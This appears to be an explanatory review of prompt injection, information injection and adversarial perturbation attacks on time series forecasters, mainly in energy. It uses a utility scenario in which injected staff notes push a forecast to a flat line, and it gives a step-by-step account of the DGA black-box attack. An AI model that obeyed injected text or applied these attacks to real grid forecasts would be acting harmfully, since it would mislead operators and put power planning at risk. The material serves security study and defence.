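# Prompt injection and tokenisation attacks on language models that forecast time series

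## How does a language model forecast a time series, and where can an attacker reach it?

Time series forecasting estimates a quantity's future values from its past ones, such as tomorrow's electricity demand from last week's. For decades forecasters did this mainly by fitting statistical formulas to each series separately. Since 2023 researchers have also used large language models, the kind of system behind chatbots, and models that share a language model's design but are trained on numbers instead of text. Some of these models are now sold commercially, including to energy companies.

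All of these models receive their input as a sequence of tokens, the units into which software splits the data. An attacker who can change that sequence can change the forecast. In prompt injection, the attacker plants text that the model follows as if the operator had written it. Tokenisation attacks instead alter past values so that the resulting tokens lead the model to a wrong prediction.

### History, horizon and error

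The past values a model uses to make a forecast are its history, and the number of future steps it predicts is its horizon. *Adversarial Vulnerabilities in Large Language Models for Time Series Forecasting* (Liu, Jiang and colleagues, 2025), an early set of attack experiments on these forecasters, used a history of 96 steps and a horizon of 48. With hourly data, that means using four days of data to predict the next two. The forecaster is a function f that takes the last T values and returns the next τ.

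A token in ordinary text is a word or part of a word, but in a forecaster it may be a digit, a numbered bin of values, or a patch, which is a short run of consecutive values that the software turns into a single vector. The context window is the largest amount of input the model can use at once, and its size varies widely between systems.

Zero-shot forecasting means predicting a series from a dataset the model never trained on, with no further training. This is most of the commercial appeal, because a company can submit a column of numbers and get a forecast without employing anyone to build a model.

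Two error measures recur in the experiments. Suppose a model forecasts electricity demand of 102, 108, 120 and 118 megawatts over four hours, and actual demand is 100, 110, 120 and 110. The forecast misses by 2, 2, 0 and 8 megawatts. Mean absolute error (MAE) is the average size of these misses, (2 + 2 + 0 + 8) / 4 = 3 megawatts. Mean squared error (MSE) squares each miss before averaging, (4 + 4 + 0 + 64) / 4 = 18. A forecast that missed by 3 megawatts every hour would have the same MAE but an MSE of only 9. So an attack that causes a large error in a single hour raises MSE more than one that spreads the same total error evenly.

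Published figures are often much smaller than these. For example, Liu and colleagues report an MSE of 0.073 and an MAE of 0.213 for one forecaster on hourly readings from electricity transformers, before any attack. Errors that small imply that the series was rescaled, and they can be meaningfully compared within a dataset but not across datasets.

### Three families of forecaster

The simplest approach is to write the series as text and have the language model behind a chatbot continue it. *Large Language Models Are Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasters* (Gruver, Finzi and colleagues, 2023) introduced a method of this kind, LLMTime. It turns the history into a string of digits with commas between time steps, which GPT-3 or LLaMA-2 continues as it would a sentence. The method samples several continuations, typically 20, and takes the median at each future step as the forecast. It requires no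 further training. The operator can add written information about the series to the same prompt, or ask the model to explain its prediction. However, digits use many tokens, and some of the longer series in the experiments did not fit into the context window. In forecasters of this type, called *digit-string forecasters* here, data and language share one channel. This matters for security because only punctuation and phrasing separate the readings from the operator's instructions.

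*Adapted language models* keep a language model at the core and build trained layers around it. The best-known example is Time-LLM, which Jin, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *TIME-LLM*, built on Llama-7B. The system cuts the series into patches, and a trained input layer translates each patch into a combination of vectors the language model already uses for words. In front of the patches goes a written prompt with three parts:

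- background on the dataset, such as the remark that electricity consumption usually peaks at noon;
- the task instruction, which gives the number of steps to predict and the number of past steps supplied;
- statistics that the software computes from the history: minimum, maximum, median, overall trend, and the five most important lags (time gaps at which the series tends to repeat itself).

Training updates only the layers around the language model, whose own weights stay frozen. After the model processes the prompt and the patches, the system discards the output at the prompt's positions, and a final trained layer converts the remaining output into the forecast.

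Time-LLM outputs a row of numbers whatever the prompt contains, so an injected instruction could at most shift the forecast. It could not make the model write a message or call a tool. The software also computes the prompt's statistics from the history, so tampered readings enter the model twice, once as patches and once as words in the prompt.

*Time series foundation models* form the third family. They usually share a language model's architecture, but they learn from a large collection of time series, without any text. For *Chronos*, Ansari, Stella and colleagues (2024) trained T5, an existing language-model design, from scratch on series whose values they had sorted into numbered bins. Its vocabulary consists only of those bins and two special tokens, one for padding and missing values and one for the end of a sequence. Google's TimesFM, described in *A decoder-only foundation model for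 time-series forecasting* (2023), uses patches instead. Salesforce's Moirai also uses patches, and it can flatten several related series into one sequence. Nixtla's TimeGPT, the earliest of the commercial models, is closed, and customers reach it over the internet.

A model in this family cannot read instructions. There is no token in Chronos for the word "ignore", or for any other word. Quinlan, Levasseur and colleagues (2026), in *Chronicle*, make the same observation as a complaint, since it means that these models cannot use the descriptions and reports that accompany most real data. Prompt injection in the strict sense therefore does not apply to Chronos, TimesFM, Moirai or TimeGPT. An attacker has to go through the numbers. (Chronicle itself is an exception: it trains one small model on text and time series together, and its input can mix the two freely.)

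The literature blurs this distinction. Liu and colleagues treat TimeGPT, LLMTime and Time-LLM as three forms of "LLM" forecaster. *Keep the Lights On, Keep the Lengths in Check*, a paper by Ma, Sun and colleagues (2025) on detecting attacks in energy forecasting, labels TimeGPT, TimesFM, Chronos and Moirai "TS-LLMs". The shared name is defensible because the models have similar architectures and altered numbers can harm all of them. But a reader who sees that "LLMs for forecasting are vulnerable" may assume that the finding covers planted text, which it cannot for most of these models.

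### Who uses them in 2026

The third family has moved fastest. Jain and Sen (2026) announced Google's newest version in *TimesFM-3* on 31 August 2026. It has 330 million parameters and was trained on more than a trillion time points. They report that such models have been adopted in retail, finance, manufacturing, healthcare and observability (monitoring computer systems through the data they emit). Google also offers the previous version as a forecasting command in its BigQuery database service. According to *Chronos-2* (Ansari, Shchur and colleagues, 2026), Amazon's current model takes up to 8,192 past steps, about eleven months of hourly readings, and predicts up to 1,024 future ones. IBM Research has released its own set of models, including some that spot anomalies in live data, for instance to prevent a network disruption or a machine breakdown.

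Google Cloud's *Charging up* describes NextEra, an American energy company, as deploying TimesFM 2.5 with a weather model to deal with ageing equipment and rapidly growing demand. Nixtla markets TimeGPT for power markets. Google Cloud (2026) announced that Santee Cooper, a South Carolina utility, is using Gemini Enterprise and a weather model for load forecasting and financial planning. Gemini is a general language model, so unlike TimesFM, it can read instructions.

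Ebrahim, Ali and El-Kotory (2026), in *Foundation or Formula?*, tested TimesFM-3 on 7,200 artificial series that it cannot have seen in training. They found that neither it nor the classical methods dominated, but that TimesFM-3 was the most consistent. Over a 12-step horizon, its error was at most 1.31 times that of the best method in every scenario, while every classical method had an error at least 2.2 times that of the best in at least one scenario. On seasonal data that suits the classical method ARIMA, an automatic version of ARIMA was 21 to 24 per cent more accurate than TimesFM-3 once it had four or more seasonal cycles to learn from. They also note that Google licenses the TimesFM-3 weights for non-commercial use only, which limits who can run a private copy.

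Specialists in power systems remain cautious about these models. *Empirical Assessment of Time-Series Foundation Models For Power System Forecasting Applications* (Za'ter and Hodge, 2026) describes their use on grids as largely underexplored. *Time Series Foundation Models for Energy Load Forecasting on Consumer Hardware* (Simeone, 2026) treats whether they are fit for mission-critical forecasting as an open question.

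Digit-string forecasters and adapted language models have less momentum. *Time Series Foundation Models for Process Model Forecasting* (Yu, Peeperkorn and colleagues, 2025) cites benchmark results in which time series foundation models generally beat forecasters built on language models. If operators keep choosing models that read only numbers, prompt injection becomes mainly a problem for the systems around the forecaster, such as assistants that summarise alarms or agents that read the news and then trade.

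### Three ways to tamper with the same forecast

A utility might forecast tomorrow's demand with a digit-string forecaster. The prompt contains four days of hourly demand readings, averaging 1,000 megawatts, and recent notes from the operations staff.

An *adversarial perturbation* is a small change to the input values, chosen to make the forecast wrong. The *perturbation budget* limits the size of the changes and how many time steps they touch. Liu and colleagues limited the change to 2 per cent of the dataset's mean, which here would be 20 megawatts per reading. On a chart of the four days, the altered line would look like the original with a little noise, but the attacker has searched for a pattern of changes that damages this model's output.

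In a *prompt injection*, the attacker would leave the readings unchanged and add a sentence to the staff notes instructing the model to drop its task and return a flat line at some chosen level. *SecInfer* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025), a paper on defending general language models, defines the attack precisely. A prompt consists of an instruction and some data, and the attacker contaminates the data with a second instruction. The attack succeeds if the response completes the attacker's task instead of the intended one. This is the indirect form, in which the malicious text arrives through material the model was only supposed to consult. In the direct form, the attacker is the user and types the instruction into the prompt. A forecasting assistant open to customers would be exposed to both forms, while an automated overnight forecast has no user typing prompts and faces mainly the indirect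 form.

*Information injection* also uses text but contains no instruction. The attacker adds a false notice that a large steelworks will close tomorrow for repairs. The model lowers its forecast, which would be right if the notice were true. This attack is awkward to defend against because a filter that looks for commands in the data won't find any. The defender would have to check whether the steelworks is really closing.

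Researchers score these attacks differently. A perturbation can worsen a forecast by any amount, so they measure how much it raises MAE or MSE. Prompt injection either succeeds or fails, so they usually report a success rate. For information injection, it is natural to compare the model's answers with and without the false evidence.

False covariates fall between the categories. Covariates are extra series that may help to explain the main one. TimesFM-3 and Chronos-2 accept them, including some whose future values the operator already knows, such as planned promotions or a weather forecast. In an example from Jain and Sen, a schedule of promotions raises forecast ice cream sales by about 20 per cent on each promotion day. A false entry in that schedule would presumably have a similar effect. The entry is false evidence, as in information injection, but it is a number, so it works even on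 a model that doesn't accept text.

Liu and colleagues observe in SecInfer that many companies now test their language models extensively for prompt injection before release, but few do the same for adversarial perturbations. Time series foundation models need more testing for adversarial perturbations than for prompt injection.

### From the sensor to the decision

A demand forecast begins with readings from meters and sensors. Collection systems carry these readings to a database that also holds data bought from outside suppliers. On a grid, the collection system is often SCADA (supervisory control and data acquisition), software that gathers measurements from remote equipment and sends commands back. Ma and colleagues point out that a forecaster's operator often only partly trusts these data sources. They cite field evidence that software and configuration flaws in the interfaces of inverters,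 the devices that connect solar panels to the grid, allowed outsiders to alter or fake measurements. Adversarial perturbations enter through these data sources, whatever kind of model makes the forecast.

Time series readings come with text, including the name, unit and description of each series, alarm messages from equipment, and staff notes. Most of this text never reaches a forecaster, but Ma and colleagues describe assistants built on language models that interpret free-form utility logs and alarms for control rooms. Anyone who can influence a log's contents, perhaps through a device name or an error message, can then add text to such a model's input.

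The prompt template is the fixed wording into which the software inserts the data. An attacker who can edit it controls the instruction and hardly needs an injection, but this normally takes access to the operator's code or configuration, or to a shared library from which the operator copied the template. Retrieved documents are much easier to tamper with. If the system searches for news or market reports before it answers, the attacker may only need a web page that the search will find.

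| Entry point | Digit-string forecaster | Adapted language model | Time series foundation model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Readings and numerical covariates | Exposed | Exposed; in Time-LLM they also alter the prompt's statistics | Exposed |
| Text fields and metadata | Exposed if the operator adds them to the prompt | Exposed if the template has a place for them | Not read as language |
| Prompt template | Exposed | Exposed | None exists |
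| Retrieved documents | Exposed if the system adds a search step | Not part of Time-LLM's design | Not read as language |

Many power plants take hours to start and can change their output only slowly, so operators must use forecasts to commit them in advance. Za'ter and Hodge list the decisions that rest on forecasts, from which generators to run to whether to build new transmission lines. Staff at Santee Cooper use weather forecasts to plan how much power to line up each day, and Power Magazine describes swings of $100,000 an hour as the target of the new forecasting effort there. These are the costs of honest errors, but they give a rough sense of what a deliberate error might be worth to someone on the other side of the market.

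After an attack, investigators might struggle to work out what happened. An expert quoted in *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand — from AI* (Wilden, 2026) said that most utilities could not reconstruct what an AI system had read, what it had done and why.

### What the attacker knows

A white-box attacker has the model's parameters and can calculate which changes to the input would do the most damage, while a black-box attacker can only send inputs and observe outputs, and has to find harmful changes by trial and error. Liu and colleagues assume a black-box attacker who also has no access to the training data or the true future values. Ma and colleagues consider black-box access the more realistic assumption for commercial services such as TimeGPT, and wrote in December 2025 that all existing attacks on these forecasters had been black-box.

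That assumption seems too favourable to the defender when the operator runs an open model. Anyone can download Chronos-2, so an attacker who knows or guesses that a utility uses it can obtain the same parameters. Ansari and colleagues report that it forecasts 100 series in 0.8 seconds on a mid-range graphics card. At that rate, an attacker could run about 450,000 trial forecasts an hour without querying the victim's system. TimeGPT, by contrast, charges by the query, and its owner can at least see unusual traffic.

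An attacker who knows the model still needs a way to change its input, and the published attacks assume a lot of access. The perturbation budget in Liu and colleagues limits the size of each change but allows changes to all 96 past steps. An intruder in the utility's database could make those changes, but someone who controls one hacked household meter could not, because the utility forecasts the sum of many thousands of meters and has already stored yesterday's readings.

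Text attacks demand less technical knowledge. An attacker can write a false notice about a steelworks without knowing the model's parameters or querying it, expecting only that the model will read the notice and treat it as true. In testing SecInfer, Liu and colleagues assumed a stronger attacker, who knows the model's parameters, the operator's instruction and the defence itself, and can use them all to optimise the wording of an injection.

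## What happens to a small change in the data when numbers become tokens?

When an attacker tampers with a meter, the forecasting model receives the altered megawatt readings as tokens, and the conversion does not preserve the size of the change. Depending on how the software encodes numbers, a change of one part in a thousand may disappear in rounding, replace every token in a reading, or change the tokens of readings the attacker did not alter.

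### Numbers written as digits

LLMTime, the digit-string method of Gruver and colleagues, divides every value by a constant so that a chosen percentile of the history equals 1, sometimes after subtracting an offset. It then rounds to a fixed number of decimals and drops the decimal point, which is redundant at a fixed precision. With two decimals, the scaled values 0.123, 1.23, 12.3 and 123.0 become 12, 123, 1230 and 12300.

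For GPT-3, the software also puts a space between the digits so that each becomes one token. Without spaces, GPT-3's byte-pair encoding, which gives common runs of characters their own token, splits 42235630 into 422, 35 and 630, and changing one digit can shift all of the splits. LLaMA-2 already gives every digit its own token, so spaces only lengthen its input, and Gruver and colleagues found that spaces made its forecasts worse. They could not easily make GPT-4 use single-digit tokens. GPT-4 forecast worse than GPT-3, which they attribute partly to its tokeniser and partly to the training that turned it into a chatbot.

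The prompting method in *Enhancing Zero-Shot Time Series Forecasting in Off-the-Shelf LLMs via Noise Injection* (2025) still uses spacing. A survey, *LLM-based Agents for Forecasting and Prediction* (2026), notes that spacing makes token boundaries more regular but uses more of the context window.

The number of tokens that change is a poor guide to how much the value has changed. Suppose the software keeps three decimals, so 0.999 becomes the tokens 9, 9, 9 and 1.000 becomes 1, 0, 0, 0. This rise of 0.001 replaces every digit and adds a token. Going from 0.111 to 0.911 is a change 800 times as large, but it replaces only one token.

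Adding 0.001 to a random three-decimal value usually changes only the last digit. It causes a carry one time in ten and changes about 1.1 digits on average. But an attacker can look for readings just below a carry. The extra digit at 1.000 also occurs in unaltered data. Gruver and colleagues deliberately avoided scaling by the maximum, so that some values in the history would have more digits than the rest and the model could produce larger numbers itself. Those examples probably reduce the effect of the extra digit, though the researchers did not measure by how much.

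A less obvious problem is that rescaling can change the digits of readings nobody tampered with. Suppose tampering moves the percentile that sets the scale from 1,000 to 1,010 megawatts. An untouched reading of 500 megawatts then goes from 0.500 to 0.495, which changes all three digits after the decimal point. A single huge outlier, however, hardly moves a percentile.

Gruver and colleagues describe a string of digits as a series of choices between ever smaller bins. The first digit picks a tenth of the range, the next digit a tenth of that, and so on. This lets a language model express fine distinctions with only ten symbols. But 0.499 and 0.500 fall into different bins at the first digit, although they are close together on the number line. A model predicting a value close to 0.5 has to divide its probability between 4 and 5 before it generates the later digits.

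*Stochasticity in Tokenisation Improves Robustness* (2026) reports that language models in general are vulnerable when the same text is split into tokens in an unusual way, and that random splits during training help. In LLMTime, the software writes the digits, so an attacker who controls only the readings cannot choose the split. A chatbot lacks this protection when someone pastes a table into it.

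### Numbers sorted into bins

The first version of Chronos replaces each value with the nearest of a fixed set of levels, a step called quantisation. Ansari and colleagues first divide every reading by a scale *s*, the mean absolute value of the history. They then assign each scaled reading to one of 4,094 evenly spaced bins between −15 and 15. *Small Vocabularies, Big Gains* (2025) calls this combination of scaling and quantisation the standard approach to tokenising time series.

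In the original units, neighbouring levels lie 30*s*/4,093 apart, or about 0.73 per cent of the scale. For 100 readings near 50, the gap is 0.37. A change of 0.05 leaves about six readings in seven in the same bin and moves the rest into a neighbouring one. The perturbation budget that Liu and colleagues used, 2 per cent of the mean, would be 1 unit here, enough to move a reading by two or three bins. Rounding therefore hides most slight measurement errors, but not changes of the size used in published attacks.

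When a reading moves by one bin, the model receives a different vector, because each bin has its own. *Understanding Transformers for Time Series* (Yu, Maddix and colleagues, 2025) points out that these vectors start out random, so the model has to learn during training which bins are neighbours. The training objective gives no direct help, because it scores only the probability the model gave to the correct bin and gives no credit for probability placed on nearby bins.

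Training seems to solve most of this problem. Yu and colleagues found a clear, orderly structure in the vectors of the trained Chronos, much clearer than in those of a text model. Ansari and colleagues found that its forecasts spread probability over adjacent bins. They suspect that giving the model explicit information about which bins are close would make it more robust where training data was scarce. For common values, then, a shift of one bin should also be a small change for the model, unlike the carry in 0.999.

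The scale is a bigger weakness. Suppose one of the 100 readings becomes 50,000, perhaps because a device reported kilowatts instead of megawatts.

| | All readings near 50 | One reading at 50,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Scale *s* | 50 | 549.5 |
| Distance between levels | 0.37 | 4.03 |
| Largest value a token can represent | 750 | 8,242 |
| Bin of a reading of 50, counting up from zero | 137th | 13th |

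Every token in the history has changed. Worse, all readings between about 48.3 and 52.4 now share a single token. If demand had been moving between 49 and 52, the model receives a flat line with one spike. The spike is clipped to 8,242, the highest value the tokens can represent, but this doesn't restore the detail in the other readings because the software has already computed the scale from the full 50,000.

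A simple range check would stop this crude attack, and milder versions have much less effect. One reading of 500, ten times too high, raises the scale only to 54.5. With the full 512 readings that the first Chronos was designed for, even the reading of 50,000 raises it only to about 148. Some tampering leaves the tokens unchanged. If an attacker raises every reading by 2 per cent, the scale also rises by 2 per cent, so the tokens stay the same and the forecast comes out 2 per cent higher when the software converts it back.

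Ansari and colleagues described both limits using data that no one had tampered with. In a series that is zero except for a spike of 1 every 20 steps, the scale is 1/20, so the largest value a token can represent is 0.75 and the model cannot reproduce the spike. A small wave on top of a large constant loses precision. If it moves between 49 and 51, it covers only five or six levels. For such series they suggest subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation before tokenising. They add that Chronos performed well on real data despite these limits.

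### Numbers grouped into patches

Patch models don't round the values. They use a small neural network to turn each patch of values into a vector. TimesFM uses patches of 32 values, and Chronos-Bolt, Amazon's successor to the first Chronos, uses patches of 16. Yu and colleagues explain that this network is smooth even before training, so similar patches produce similar vectors. A tiny change therefore doesn't have a sudden effect by causing a carry or crossing a bin edge.

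According to *Preliminary Insights in Chronos Frequency Data Understanding and Reconstruction* (2026), Chronos-Bolt still scales the data by subtracting the mean of the history and dividing by the standard deviation. With one reading at 50,000, the mean becomes 549.5 and the standard deviation about 4,970. Readings of 48 and 52 then differ by only 0.0008 after scaling, while the outlier is almost 10. Rounding doesn't remove the difference between the ordinary readings, but the network has to detect it alongside a value thousands of times larger.

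In Chronos-2, Ansari and colleagues apply the inverse hyperbolic sine after this scaling. This function leaves values near zero almost unchanged and compresses large ones roughly as a logarithm does. It reduces the outlier from almost 10 to about 3. It can't undo the outlier's effect on the ordinary readings, because the mean and standard deviation used to scale them already include the outlier. Ansari and colleagues call the procedure "robust scaling", but its stated purpose is to limit the influence of outliers on training, not to defend against tampering. Quinlan and colleagues use the same formula in Chronicle.

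Cutting a series into patches causes a different kind of distortion. Tian, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Time Series Tokenization from a Frequency Perspective*, analysed it in terms of frequencies, the fast and slow cycles that add up to a series. A short window can't separate cycles of similar length, and the abrupt cuts at its edges spread each cycle across the whole spectrum. A patch therefore preserves the exact values but obscures patterns longer than itself, so the model has to piece them together from many patches. Their alternative, TimeFT, separates the series into frequency bands before making tokens.

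### What happens when the data is noisy?

The most direct evidence on digit-string forecasters comes from Park, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting LLMs as Zero-Shot Time-Series Forecasters*. They gave several GPT and LLaMA models the histories of eight real series as text, first clean and then with noise. The series came from the Monash archive, a public collection of forecasting datasets. They compared these models with DLinear-S and RLinear-S, two simple linear models trained only on the one history supplied for the forecast.

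Gaussian noise changes a reading by a random amount drawn from a bell curve. Constant noise adds a fixed amount, and "missing" noise replaces the reading with a constant, often zero. The table gives the mean absolute error in each condition.

| Model | Clean | Gaussian | Constant | Missing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0.825 | 0.922 | 0.902 | 0.990 |
| GPT-4 | 0.696 | 0.733 | 0.785 | 0.912 |
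| LLaMA 2 7B | 0.888 | 0.883 | 0.938 | 0.948 |
| LLaMA 2 70B | 0.720 | 0.778 | 0.877 | 0.840 |
| LLaMA 3 8B | 0.721 | 1.031 | 0.897 | 1.000 |
| LLaMA 3 70B | 0.701 | 0.887 | 0.818 | 0.846 |
| DLinear-S | 0.707 | 0.706 | 0.712 | 0.711 |
| RLinear-S | 0.718 | 0.720 | 0.717 | 0.744 |

On clean data, the best language models were about as accurate as the linear models. Gaussian noise raised the error of LLaMA 3 8B by 43 per cent and nearly doubled its mean squared error, from 1.02 to 1.97. GPT-4's score worsened by 5 per cent under Gaussian noise but by 31 per cent under missing noise. DLinear-S stayed within 1 per cent of its clean score throughout.

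LLaMA 2 7B is the exception among the language models. Its mean absolute error fell very slightly under Gaussian noise, and its mean squared error fell from 1.54 to 1.41. It also had the worst score on clean data, so perhaps it had little accuracy to lose.

Gruver and colleagues wrote missing values into the prompt as "NaN" ("not a number") and found LLaMA-2 70B fairly resilient to them. That result may not hold when a failed meter reports zero, because nothing in the input marks the zero as a missing reading.

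Park and colleagues also tested periodic noise. Adding a sine wave to the series raised GPT-4o's error from 0.673 to 0.786, and replacing the series with a sine wave raised it to 0.907. The linear models' error barely changed in either case. This is odd for replacement, which they describe as complete, because a forecaster whose input contains nothing of the original series shouldn't be able to predict it as well as before. Either the wave replaced only part of each history, or the linear models' forecasts depended little on their input. In the second case, their stability would be weaker evidence that they are robust to noise.

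A further test used artificial series from mathematical functions, such as a sine wave with a trend, on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-4 continued the clean curves perfectly. Adding Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.001, which is invisible on a chart, raised its error significantly. If the software keeps three decimals, noise of that size changes the digits of about six readings in ten.

Eight series is a small sample, and Park and colleagues give no confidence intervals for the language models because repeated runs cost too much, so GPT-4's 5 per cent could be due to chance. They don't state how large the noise on the Monash series was. The noise was also random, whereas an attacker would search for the most harmful change.

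Tian and colleagues provide a partial comparison for patches. They added Gaussian noise to electricity transformer readings and measured the squared error of PatchTST, a patch-based forecaster that learns each dataset separately. The error rose gradually, by 7 per cent at a noise level of 0.2, 24 per cent at 0.6 and 50 per cent at 1.0. The data were probably standardised, since the error values are small, so noise of 1.0 would be as large as the series' own variation. TimeFT's error rose by only 35 per cent at that level. These results do not carry over directly to TimesFM or Chronos-2, since the study left out pretrained foundation models because of the cost.

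*Beyond Uniform Tokens* (2026) tested language models that take in a series through trained layers, using noise from a thousandth to a tenth of the signal's power. A version that merged redundant series tokens outperformed the original by a wider margin as the noise increased, which suggests that averaging over tokens removes some of the noise.

### Is tokenisation really to blame?

Park and colleagues suggest that token-based encoding may amplify distortions instead of reflecting the actual numerical differences, but they write that the mechanism needs deeper investigation. None of their experiments changed only the encoding.

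At least two other explanations are possible. The first is that the linear models learn from the noisy history, and fitting a line through many noisy points averages the noise out, whereas the language models do no such fitting. The second is that language models are very good at copying. Gruver and colleagues argue that their tendency to repeat sequences lets them continue a periodic series. On a clean artificial curve the same digits may repeat exactly, and noise of 0.001 destroys that repetition, so a model that relied on copying would do badly even with an ideal encoding.

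Comparing models doesn't settle the question either. LLaMA 2 gives each digit its own token, while LLaMA 3 can merge up to three digits into one token. Under Gaussian noise, LLaMA 2 70B lost 8 per cent and LLaMA 3 70B lost 27 per cent, as one would expect if merged digits were the problem. But GPT-4 merges digits too, and it lost only 5 per cent.

A fairly easy experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers could raise one reading in a history from 0.498 to 0.499, then return to the original history and raise a similar reading from 0.499 to 0.500. Both changes are the same size, but the first alters one digit and the second, which involves a carry, alters all three. Researchers could repeat this for many readings, with enough samples to average out the model's randomness, and compare how far the forecasts move. If the changes that involve a carry move the forecasts further, the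 encoding is responsible.

An experiment that needs more compute would train the same model from scratch twice on the same series, once with digits and once with patches, and add identical noise to both. Chronos and Chronos-Bolt are close to such a pair, since both build on the T5 language-model design. But Chronos-Bolt also has a different training objective and predicts many steps at once, so comparing the two wouldn't isolate the effect of the tokens.

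### Can rounding protect a forecaster?

Turning numbers into discrete tokens may instead make an attacker's work harder, partly because any change that stays inside a bin has no effect, as described above. Wider bins would absorb more changes. With 300 levels instead of 4,094 over the same range, neighbouring levels would be 10 per cent of the scale apart, and a 2 per cent change would cross an edge only about one time in five.

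Wider bins absorb more small changes, but they can make forecasts less accurate. Ansari and colleagues expect large rounding errors from a vocabulary that is too small, and too few training examples per bin from one that is too large. In their tests, one measure of accuracy improved modestly as the vocabulary grew, while another improved at first and then got worse. An attacker who can make a few more queries would also look for readings near the edge of a bin, where a small change can still alter the token.

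The other part of the case is that rounding leaves a white-box attacker without useful gradients. Such an attacker normally calculates how much the forecast error would change if each reading rose very slightly, then pushes every reading in the direction that increases the error. This works on a patch model because the whole path from reading to forecast is smooth. Rounding turns the path into a staircase. The slope is zero on each step, so the calculated effect of any small change is zero, and the slope is undefined at the edges between steps.

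Rounding values into bins obstructs attacks that use gradients, but the model remains vulnerable. An attacker can calculate gradients using a smooth approximation of the rounding, then check which of the suggested changes actually alter the forecast. They can also try changes one by one without gradients, as a black-box attacker has to do anyway. Replacing bins with patches removes the sudden jumps, but it also gives usable gradients to anyone who downloads the model.

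### Which current models still round?

Most of the leading forecasters no longer do. The following grouping draws on lists by Yu and colleagues and by Quinlan and colleagues.

| How values enter the model | Examples |
|---|---|
| As written digits | LLMTime; any chatbot that receives a column of numbers as text |
| As discrete levels or codes | The first Chronos, WaveToken, TOTEM, ChatTime |
| As continuous values, usually in patches | TimesFM, Moirai, Time-MoE, Chronos-Bolt, Chronos-2, Chronicle |

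Sources disagree about how Chronos-2 tokenises data. Quinlan and colleagues give both it and the first Chronos as examples of "scalar tokenization", but Ansari and colleagues say it splits the data into non-overlapping patches, which a neural network converts into vectors. So the limits of the 2024 bins apply only to operators who still run the first Chronos.

Digits remain in more places than the table shows. Time-LLM, for example, includes the maximum of the series as text in its prompt. If that maximum goes from 0.999 to 1.000, the patches hardly change, but every digit of the maximum in the prompt does.

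Researchers are also returning to discrete tokens, mostly for reasons other than forecasting accuracy. These tokens let a time series share a sequence with words. The model in *Eliciting Chain-of-Thought Reasoning for Time Series Analysis using Reinforcement Learning* (2025), for instance, converts patches into codes and adds these codes to a language model's vocabulary. It refines each code in several stages because small numerical differences often matter.

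*Time Series as Language* (Zhang, Qi and colleagues, 2026) describes UniTok, a tokeniser that uses a neural network to learn 1,940 codes for typical shapes. After the first few tokens, each code covers 16 time steps. A small change to one reading either leaves the code unchanged or replaces it with another, which then represents all 16 steps. Each token also depends on the values before it, so an early change can alter later tokens.

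Unlike Chronos, UniTok sets its scale from the minimum and maximum of the first 128 values when a series has at least that many. An absurd reading after that does not affect the scale, but a single one among the first 128 sets it for the whole series. An attacker therefore has a reason to target the oldest readings, which an operator may be least likely to check again.

The tokeniser then writes the scale into the sequence as hexadecimal digits, copied from the way computers store numbers. This brings back the problem of 0.999, because 0.999 is written as 3F7FBE77 and 1.000 as 3F800000, so a change of 0.001 replaces six of the eight tokens. Zhang and colleagues concentrate on accuracy and report no noise test in the main text of their paper, so it is unknown whether this affects the forecast.

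Their forecasting model can also read similar series as examples before it predicts, which improves its results but adds another input that someone could alter. On GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of 97 forecasting tasks, its scaled error (lower is better) was 0.851 without examples and 0.824 with them. The first Chronos scored 0.876, Chronos-Bolt 0.808 and Chronos-2 0.698. An operator who only wants forecasts has little reason to return to discrete tokens yet.

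## How are past values altered so that the forecast goes wrong?

The tests on the Monash series showed that random noise alone worsens many digit-string forecasts. An attacker who can experiment with the model can instead search for the changes that worsen the forecast most within a fixed limit.

### The attack as an optimisation problem

Let X be the history, f the forecaster and Y the true future values. The attacker adds a list of changes ρ, one for each past time step, and L measures the error, for instance as MSE. The attacker's problem is then:

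maximise L(f(X + ρ), Y), where no single change in ρ is larger than ε

The limit ε is the perturbation budget, such as the 2 per cent of mean demand in the earlier example of the utility.

When the attacker alters the past values, the true future values, Y, do not exist yet. Liu and colleagues give the example of a share price forecast made at 10:00 for 10:05. To calculate which changes would increase the error most, the attacker needs the 10:05 price, which is known only after the forecast is out. Attacks on image classifiers don't have this problem, because the attacker can see what is in the picture.

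The attacker can instead replace Y with the model's own forecast from the unaltered history, and push the new forecast as far from that as possible. This only works well if the original forecast was good. If the model was going to predict 1,100 megawatts and demand turns out to be 1,150, an attack that raises the forecast to 1,140 makes it more accurate. The attacker also has to start from some random change to the history. Before any change, the squared error between the two forecasts is at its minimum of zero, so its gradient is zero and doesn't indicate which direction to move.

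The other way is to choose a target sequence and pull the forecast towards it, minimising the distance to the target instead of maximising the error. Liu and colleagues prefer this method because they think targeted attacks are more effective in forecasting, since a target gives the search a specific direction.

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, use one formula for both versions. The attacker maximises σ × L, where L measures how far the forecast is from a reference sequence, and σ is +1 to move the forecast away from that sequence or −1 to move it closer. Each target is the model's own forecast multiplied by a constant, plus an amount that can vary over time. If the forecast is 1,000, 1,050, 1,100 and 1,050 megawatts, a drift of 10 megawatts per step gives a target of 1,010, 1,070, 1,130 and 1,090. Other settings shrink the whole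 forecast, turn its peaks into troughs or shift only a few chosen hours.

Someone with money at stake would want a target like that, since it looks plausible and is wrong in a known direction. Liu and colleagues instead use Gaussian white noise, which consists of unrelated random numbers drawn from a bell curve. This is reasonable for testing whether an attacker can wreck a forecast, but it is less useful to a real attacker because an operator would probably notice a demand forecast that looked random.

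### Directional Gradient Approximation, step by step

Liu and colleagues call their black-box method Directional Gradient Approximation (DGA). Their project page includes code for attacking TimeGPT, which works as follows:

1. Draw the target, one random number for each step of the horizon, on the scale of the standardised data.
2. Draw a *probe*, a small random change for every reading in the history, between −ε/2 and +ε/2.
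3. Ask the model for two forecasts, one from the history with the probe added and one from the original history.
4. For each forecast, add up its absolute distances from the target. Subtract the second total from the first. The result, Δ, is positive if the probe moved the forecast away from the target and negative if it moved it closer.
5. Divide Δ by each element of the probe. Liu and colleagues treat the resulting list as an approximate gradient, meaning an estimate of how the distance responds to each reading.
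6. Keep only the sign of each element, multiply by ε and add the result to the original history.

Every reading therefore moves up or down by the full budget. The final step is at least twice as large as the probe at every reading and about four times as large on average.

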